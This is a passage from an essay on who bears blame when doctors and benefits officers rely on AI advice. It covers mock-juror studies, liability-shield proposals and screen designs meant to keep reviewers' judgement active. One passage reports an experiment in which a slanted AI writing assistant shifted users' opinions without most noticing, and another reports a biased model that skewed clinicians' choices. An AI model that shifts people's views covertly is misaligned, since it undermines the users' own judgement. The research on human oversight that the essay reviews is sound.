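A responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, while a crumple zone concerns who gets it, so both can occur in the same case. An organisation can create a crumple zone by denying that there is a gap. Suppose X-ray software misses a case of pneumonia in a way that nobody on the ward could have detected. The hospital says a qualified doctor is responsible because she approved the reading. The patient now has someone to blame, but the doctor has no more control than before. The hospital has hidden the gap by blaming an employee, whereas in an ethics sink the machine is blamed.

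Contracts can also protect companies from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Keeping a human in the loop can therefore protect the seller even if it does little for the patient.

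### Why developers should share responsibility

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that it is unjust to hold clinicians solely responsible for judgements that AI has shaped. They distinguish prospective responsibility, a duty to look after someone's interests, from retrospective responsibility, answering for harm already done. Doctors have both, because they owe their patients care and can lose their registration if they fall short. Software developers have no comparable professional duty or regulator.

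Smith and colleagues think developers should have both kinds of responsibility too. A company that designs software to influence treatment intends to affect patients, so it should accept a duty of care towards them. If it fails in that duty and a patient suffers, it is retrospectively responsible as long as it acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

A company chooses to sell medical software, but a doctor may have less choice about using it if a national body has recommended it, her hospital has bought it and her insurer expects her to use it. The company cannot predict every wrong output, but it can predict that there will be some and that doctors will miss some of them. This partly answers Matthias, since a company that cannot predict a particular error may still be to blame for selling a product it knew would make errors.

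One of their examples is a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Asthmatics with pneumonia survived more often because hospitals sent them to intensive care, so the model learned that asthma lowered the risk. No hospital used the model, but if one had, it might have sent home a patient who needed urgent treatment. Smith and colleagues would hold both the doctor and the developer responsible, because each should have realised that the patient was at high risk.

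In their view, a developer who warns that outputs may be wrong is still responsible. The warning puts the doctor in a no-win position, because she must check the software's answers even though the hospital bought it because it could find things she cannot. She is at fault if she follows a wrong answer or rejects a right one, and she may have no way to tell whether an answer is right.

The dilemma is most convincing when the doctor cannot see the software's reasoning and has no other evidence. Smith and colleagues accept that their argument would have "less bite" if AI could explain itself adequately. It is also weaker in the asthma case, where the doctor's training should have alerted her. Her share of the blame should therefore depend on the type of error. If the software misreads a faint shadow on an X-ray, the developer bears much of the responsibility. If nobody asks a man of eighty whether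 anyone is at home with him, the developer has a good defence. Smith and colleagues agree that shares should vary by case. They want the parties to agree criteria before anyone uses the software, but they don't propose any.

They also consider the objection that it hardly matters whom the law blames, because a doctor's employer usually pays the damages. They reply that a lawsuit can harm the doctor's career and personal life even if it costs her no money. A company that never pays for its errors also has little reason to make its product safer than it needs to be to sell.

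### What mock jurors decide

Mock jurors tend to blame a doctor more when AI has contradicted her. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung abnormality that turned out to be cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what participants heard about AI. The results for the brain bleed were as follows:

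| What participants heard | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its all-clear results are sometimes wrong (with the rate) | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when AI had also missed it. In both cases, participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had contradicted the AI.

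Some extra blame for ignoring a flag is reasonable, because a flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again. But Bernstein suspects that people also believe AI is almost always right, and AJMC (2026) quotes him on "magical thinking about AI". The effect of the error rates supports him, since they change how much a juror should trust the flag but not what the radiologist did.

A jury also sees an unrepresentative sample of overrides. Suppose software flags 100 scans for a bleed, but only ten show one. A radiologist dismisses 80 of the flags, 79 of them correctly. The patient whose bleed she missed sues, and the jury hears about a doctor who dismissed a correct warning. Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed long before modern AI that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse an expert for missing an abnormality once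 they can see it themselves. With AI, jurors also learn that the software flagged the abnormality at the time.

The percentages may not hold in real trials, where expert witnesses testify about what a competent doctor would have done. There are also few real cases to compare them with. Richard Anderson, who heads the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

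The way a radiologist uses AI also affects how jurors judge her. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a second experiment, in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Some heard that she had reviewed the scan only after the AI flagged it, and others that she had read it twice. Bettelheim reports that double-checking could reduce a doctor's legal risk, if she has time to do it. AJMC notes that it might not help her when the AI also misses the abnormality.

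### Blame for doctors and hospitals

A 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* by Christopher Myers, Yemeng Lu-Myers and Shefali Patil cites other studies that found the same tendency to blame the doctor. People in these studies consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, healthcare organisations or regulators. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarises the article's argument that doctors must avoid both relying on bad advice and ignoring good advice, often without knowing how the AI reached its answer. Myers and his colleagues want hospitals to track when AI helps and when it fails, and to share the results with doctors. This would give doctors more control as well as less blame. The article presents an argument and no new data.

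People also blame hospitals. The University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science describes two experiments, led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim and published in 2026. People were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain or consider legal action after a harmful event that involved AI than after one that involved only a human physician. They reacted less strongly when they thought the physician was working actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

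This gives hospitals a reason to avoid token review only if the public can tell it from careful review. The researchers told participants how involved the physician had been. Real patients mostly have to rely on what the hospital tells them, so a hospital might reduce its share of the blame by advertising careful review without paying for it.

### How fear of blame affects decisions

The mock-jury results give a doctor a reason to follow AI even when she disagrees with it, because she is more likely to lose a lawsuit over a missed bleed if she overrode the AI's flag. A doctor who wants to avoid being sued will therefore give AI warnings more weight than their accuracy justifies. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves by ordering extra scans and tests that cost money and make patients anxious.

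The hospital doctor has a harder choice. She has noticed that her patient's wife depends on him, and after weighing the risks she thinks he should go home with tablets. If she admits him because she is afraid of how overriding the AI would look in court, she has noticed and weighed the moral reasons but not acted on them. She has the same formal authority as before, but using it has become riskier for her.

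HealthExec reports that an earlier analysis in *JAMA* by the law professor W. Nicholson Price and colleagues found a similar problem in malpractice law itself. A doctor takes a legal risk if she rejects AI advice that matches established guidelines to give more personal care, or if she follows AI advice that departs from them. She is safest when she does what both the AI and the guidelines recommend. The law therefore protects her least when a patient's circumstances call for something unusual, which is when her moral judgement matters most. Price and colleagues, however, expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

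Uncertainty about liability can also discourage doctors from using AI. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist said that the lack of liability rules makes each AI-assisted decision "feel like standing on sand". Nearly everyone interviewed thought this gap made clinicians less willing to rely on AI. Many doctors also expect to take the blame. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents said the clinician alone would be responsible if AI contributed to an adverse event, 48% said the clinician would share responsibility, and nobody said the developer alone would be responsible.

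Some fear of blame is useful, since people examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it. But the penalty in these experiments depends on whether the doctor disagreed with the AI, and is a poor measure of how carefully she thought.

### The proposed liability shield

According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association (AMA) called in November 2026 for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI injures a patient even though they used it as intended. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to be required to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation.

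The last part directly addresses the "AI penalty" that the mock jurors imposed. The policy also reflects a principle in the AMA's October framework for AI agents. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This is close to what Smith and colleagues want, and it would rule out most moral crumple zones.

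But a shield can also protect bad doctors. Suppose one doctor examines the man with pneumonia and sends him home, arranging for a nurse to visit and telling him when to come back. Another sends a similar patient home without looking at his X-ray. Both declined a recommendation to admit, so a broad shield would protect both, and the second patient would lose much of his power to demand an explanation. Shielding doctors who follow AI has the same problem, because it could protect those who approve its recommendations without checking them. In *Why care resists coding*, Wagner similarly warns that combining AI with human care can spread accountability too thinly unless hospitals keep someone clearly answerable.

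A narrower law could avoid much of this by providing that disagreeing with AI is not in itself evidence of negligence, and leaving the court to examine the doctor's reasons. The first doctor would have a good defence and the second would not. For doctors who follow AI, protection depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the intended use includes a real review, a doctor who approves everything unread has not used the software as intended and should lose the protection.

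Paying for harm is also different from being accountable for it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* warns that people often confuse legal liability with clinicians' duty to review outputs, hospitals' duty to oversee systems, and vendors' duties over accuracy and transparency. A developer could pay the damages while the doctor still explained her decision to the patient and, if necessary, to her professional regulator.

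### Other ways to share the cost

Each group in this debate tends to favour rules that put the burden on somebody else. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

In England and Wales, an injured patient may find it easier to sue the doctor than the developer. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, explains that product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. That law would cover AI built into a smart fridge but probably doesn't cover standalone software, so the patient would usually have to prove negligence. This is difficult when several companies have contributed to an AI system. Negligence law is flexible, though, because a court can ask who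 owed the patient a duty and who failed to meet it.

A more radical idea is to make the AI company the healthcare provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group. Under the bill, states would license companies to treat patients through AI, in some cases without human supervision. The company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who relied on its service, so no doctor would have to take the blame for decisions she didn't make. But if a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions, which did not pass.

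Patients could also receive compensation without proving who was at fault. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* proposes insurance or a collective fund, together with a system for investigating accidents. This would help patients whose injuries fall into a real responsibility gap. However, if careless developers paid the same amount into the fund as careful ones, the incentive that Smith and colleagues want would disappear. The fund could charge developers more when investigators find that their products caused avoidable harm.

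KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that a new California law instead requires health facilities, as employers, to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. This could protect the hospital doctor from a manager who punishes overrides, but it would not stop a patient from suing her.

### When the agency answers for its officials

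A claimant who contests a benefits decision usually appeals against or sues the agency rather than the officer, and the state pays if it loses. In Robodebt, for example, the Australian government conceded in court that the debts had no proper legal basis. Many officials therefore already have much of the protection from lawsuits that the AMA wants for doctors.

Their experience suggests that such protection is not enough to make people disagree with software. The Polish job-centre staff who left more than 99% of automated results unchanged cited lack of time and fear of their supervisors. An official can also end up in a moral crumple zone without being sued, as the Detroit detective did when his department disciplined him after a false facial recognition match. Shielding doctors from liability would have similar limits if hospitals could still punish them for overriding the software or give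 them too little time to review its results.

Making the agency liable is partly fair, because it chose the software and set the officers' workload. But taxpayers provide the money, so the officials who made those choices may lose nothing. And if the mother wins her appeal, the agency can send her the missing payment without explaining who set the fraud threshold or whether the officer ever opened her note.

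## Which designs keep the reviewer thinking

Winning an appeal would get the mother her money, but a better screen might have led the officer to read her note before deciding. The only choice that the value hierarchy for his fraud model left to experiment was whether he should record a provisional decision before seeing the flag. Researchers have tested that order and several other design features, mostly on factual errors and seldom on moral ones.

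### Competence, values and warning signs

Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI advice can erode both components of a professional's autonomy in her field. They define these as skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements, and authentic value-formation, the ability to develop values that are really hers.

Competence suffers because AI, unlike an MRI scanner, gives few signs that it is failing, so nothing prompts an experienced doctor to slow down and stop relying on intuition.

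An AI assistant can shift people's values without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. Buijsman and colleagues doubt that a value changed in this way is authentically the person's own, because someone who cannot become aware of the change cannot judge whether it fits her other commitments.

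Their first remedy is to give people their own work instead of having them correct the AI's. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and the woman was sent for further tests if either reading was suspicious. This was more sensitive than screening by two radiologists, and the radiologist still practised her skill on every scan. DWP similarly separates roles by hiding its fraud flags from officers.

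The rule for combining the two judgements has moral consequences of its own. Suppose an officer and a fraud model each wrongly flag 10 of every 100 honest claimants, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one flag is enough to stop a payment, 19 of the 100 lose their money. If two are required, only one person does, but more fraud gets through. Stopping payments on a single flag could therefore be cruel, even though the same rule suits cancer screening.

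The second remedy is to build in "defeaters", information that gives a user reason to doubt an output. A defeater can be a warning that a case is unlike those in the training data, or evidence for a different conclusion. The American system NarxCare, which estimates the risk that patients who request opioids are addicted, counts painkillers that they bought for their pets. If the software highlighted prescriptions from vets, doctors could see an innocent explanation for a high risk estimate. But doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk their licences, so a warning may not be enough to make them act on their doubts.

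The third remedy is to support reflection through regular practice without AI and "positive friction", deliberate interruptions that make people aware of how they are using a system. Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user's values, but that could backfire. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on countering bias, cites an experiment in which people who thought they had customised a system followed its recommendations more, whether or not these were accurate.

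Buijsman and colleagues concede that evidence for defeaters is "still wanting" and that friction needs more testing. Their framework lists things to try, and most of the evidence for particular designs comes from other researchers.

### Judging before seeing the AI

Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick, automatic decisions.

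In the main test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

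| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong suggestions lowered participants' accuracy, and forcing recovered a little less than half of that loss. Forcing did not improve accuracy overall, probably because participants also rejected a few more correct suggestions. The three devices did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that having participants judge first works better than giving them a button.

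Participants were best at resisting wrong suggestions when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding thinking. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers do. But *Who Does What?*, which surveys the roles people give language models, cites research in which forcing people to think made automation bias worse or contributed to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

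Giving their own judgment before seeing the AI's has helped medical staff less. In the heart-sound experiment, it did not protect them from a failing system. Everett and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, compared the two orders in their trial of a customised GPT-4 (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. That gap could easily be chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who saw the AI's assessment first did 8.9% better.

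Doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they went first, compared with 631 when the AI went first. The difference grew from 57 to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

Doctors who gave their diagnoses first may also have received a less independent second opinion, because they pasted their own answers into the system. In the 58 cases the researchers checked, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% when the AI had. Telling the AI to disregard the doctor's answers did not always prevent this. A hospital could avoid the problem by giving the AI only the patient's file.

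These results conflict less than they seem to. Everett and colleagues used an AI system that was usually right, so their averages are weak evidence of how well people were protected from wrong advice. The heart-sound system did make mistakes, but participants had only an ambiguous recording to check it against. In the meal experiment, people could see in the picture the ingredient that the AI had missed. Judging first may therefore help mainly when reviewers have clear evidence of their own, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

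A first judgement can also be wrong. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. If the officer has already decided that the mother is lying, a fraud flag will probably make him more certain.

### Explanations and stated confidence

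Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, repeat a warning that explanations of opaque models are "fool's gold", because software generates them after the output and they may not be the actual reasons for it. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy.

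*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. A list of 15 weighted characteristics does not meet that condition, but "The address on this form differs from the one on file" does, because the officer can compare the addresses in seconds and look for a reason.

Leaving out part of an explanation can also make people think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions among 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and another 210 correcting spelling and grammar. A benefits agency should be careful with partial explanations, because an officer who has only some of the reasons for a flag can't give the claimant the rest.

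Displaying the AI's confidence has less support. In some rounds of the meal experiment, the screen also showed the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was uncertain, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone. Buijsman and colleagues add that such estimates are unreliable, since tiny changes to an input can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. If everything in the mother's recorded data looked ordinary, neither a confidence figure nor a warning about unusual cases would help her. The reviewer would need to see her own note on the same screen as the flag to have a reason to doubt the flag.

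### Evidence instead of a verdict

Software can set out evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. Everett and colleagues built a system that produced a table of possible diagnoses, marked whether the doctor or the AI had suggested each one, and listed the findings for and against it. Doctors gained more from this system than earlier participants had from ordinary GPT-4. The table may explain some of the difference, but the later participants were also more used to AI, and the new system differed from ordinary GPT-4 in several ways. Among doctors who assessed cases before seeing the AI's assessment, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it, but fell in 8%.

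The experiment that comes closest to testing moral judgement changed only the wording of the advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of eight invented calls to a crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. They also trained one model to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men.

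Without AI, participants treated the groups alike. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were about 50% higher for Black men than for white men, and for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same model only flagged a call "for risk of violence", neither gap appeared. Other participants' results followed the same pattern.

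The flag worked partly because it influenced people less. Clinicians still gave some weight to flags from an unbiased model, but the other participants showed no clear sign of following them, so softer wording may also lead people to ignore good advice. The summaries stated each man's race outright, which may have put participants on guard against their own prejudices.

This result suggests showing the benefits officer "high risk" rather than "refuse payment". A statement about the address would be even more descriptive, because it concerns only the form and makes no judgement about the claimant, but Adam and colleagues did not test such wording.

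Forcing devices have done worse at reducing bias. *AI Watchdog* reports a 2026 experiment with 373 participants in which three such devices failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an agency worried about discrimination should work on the wording before adding delays.

### Software that asks questions

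Reflection machines are programs that question the reviewer about a decision instead of making one. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke suggest that when software estimates a patient's chance of surviving a year, it could ask the doctor which other clinical, psychosocial or environmental factors she has considered. Patients could mark the treatment goals that matter to them. A question about who depends on the patient would bring up the wife at home even if the doctor had missed his remark. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) proposes that software also point out people's possible moral blind spots.

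These proposals address moral judgement most directly but have the least evidence. Researchers have found that explanations phrased as questions help people judge whether an argument is logical, which is a different skill from moral judgement. *Reflection Before Action* (2025) offers a way to score how broadly and deeply people think before a major personal decision, but a high score does not mean they decided well.

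There is better evidence that an interruption can get a professional to assess the patient in person. In a trial with 561 neurology patients, a pop-up alert led clinicians to assess suicide risk in person significantly more often than an alert that did not interrupt them (Solomon, 2025, *Interruptive Clinical Decision Support Prompts More Suicide Risk Assessments*). The pop-up prompted a conversation and left the judgement to the clinician. Pop-ups might work less well if every patient's file triggered one.

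Designers have hardly explored gentler ways to encourage reflection. *Reflective Computing* (2026) examined 12 AI systems for decision-making and writing and found that none invited people to reflect and only one supported reflection over time. When these systems slowed people down, they usually imposed a pause.

### Sending only some cases to people

The best evidence for selective referral is the MASAI trial, in which AI decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist. But that trial tested a factual judgement, and referral based on the AI's uncertainty could still miss cases that need moral judgement.

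*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) would instead require human intervention when a decision is high-risk or irreversible. For a benefits agency, that would mean human intervention in at least every proposed refusal. This rule doesn't depend on the model recognising its own limits, but nobody has tested it. The agency should also send officers some ordinary claims, as DWP does, or they may assume that every file they receive is suspect.

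### Planted errors

An agency also needs to know whether its reviewers are thinking. Fischer and Schraffenberger say in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that no simple measure exists, and they propose a questionnaire. But the answers may be misleading. In *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study, physicians' sense of final responsibility depended more on feeling in charge than on the control they actually had.

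The agency can instead measure behaviour by planting fictional files with wrong flags. One a day would take seven of the officer's 420 minutes. After 20 days, an officer who had caught 16 of the 20 would score 80%, but his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The agency should therefore pool the results and use them to judge the system and the workload, not to rank officers.

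The agency can test reviewers' moral attention as well as their factual accuracy by planting pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's explanation. The sepsis review recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice, but it is unclear whether planted errors make people more vigilant or only measure how vigilant they are.

### A screen for the benefits officer

When the officer opens the mother's file, he should first see her note beside the two addresses, with no score. He records a provisional decision and a short reason. The flag then appears as a plain statement about the address, and he can keep or change his decision. If he still intends to refuse, the screen prompts him to record which innocent explanations he has ruled out and how. The agency keeps both decisions, so it can count how often he changes his decision after seeing the flag, and in which direction.

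| Element | Mainly guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's note beside the facts that raised the flag | Factual and moral oversights | Indirect: explanations help when they are quick to check |
| Provisional decision before the flag | Factual errors | Mixed: forcing helped the public with meals; judging first did not help with heart sounds |
| A description, never "refuse" | Bias in the model | One large experiment, on emergency calls |
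| Question before a refusal | Moral oversights | None for moral judgement; a pop-up did prompt more suicide-risk assessments |
| An officer decides every refusal | Unconsidered refusals | Untested proposal |
| Planted and paired files | Inattention of both kinds | Sound as a measurement; unproven as a way to improve vigilance |

The screen leaves out the model's percentage confidence, which did not help in the meal experiment.

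If the provisional decision adds about 57 seconds per file, as it did for the doctors, the officer can handle 53 files a day instead of 60. The question before a refusal would lower that number further. If his managers still expect 60, he will have to read less of each file to make up the time.
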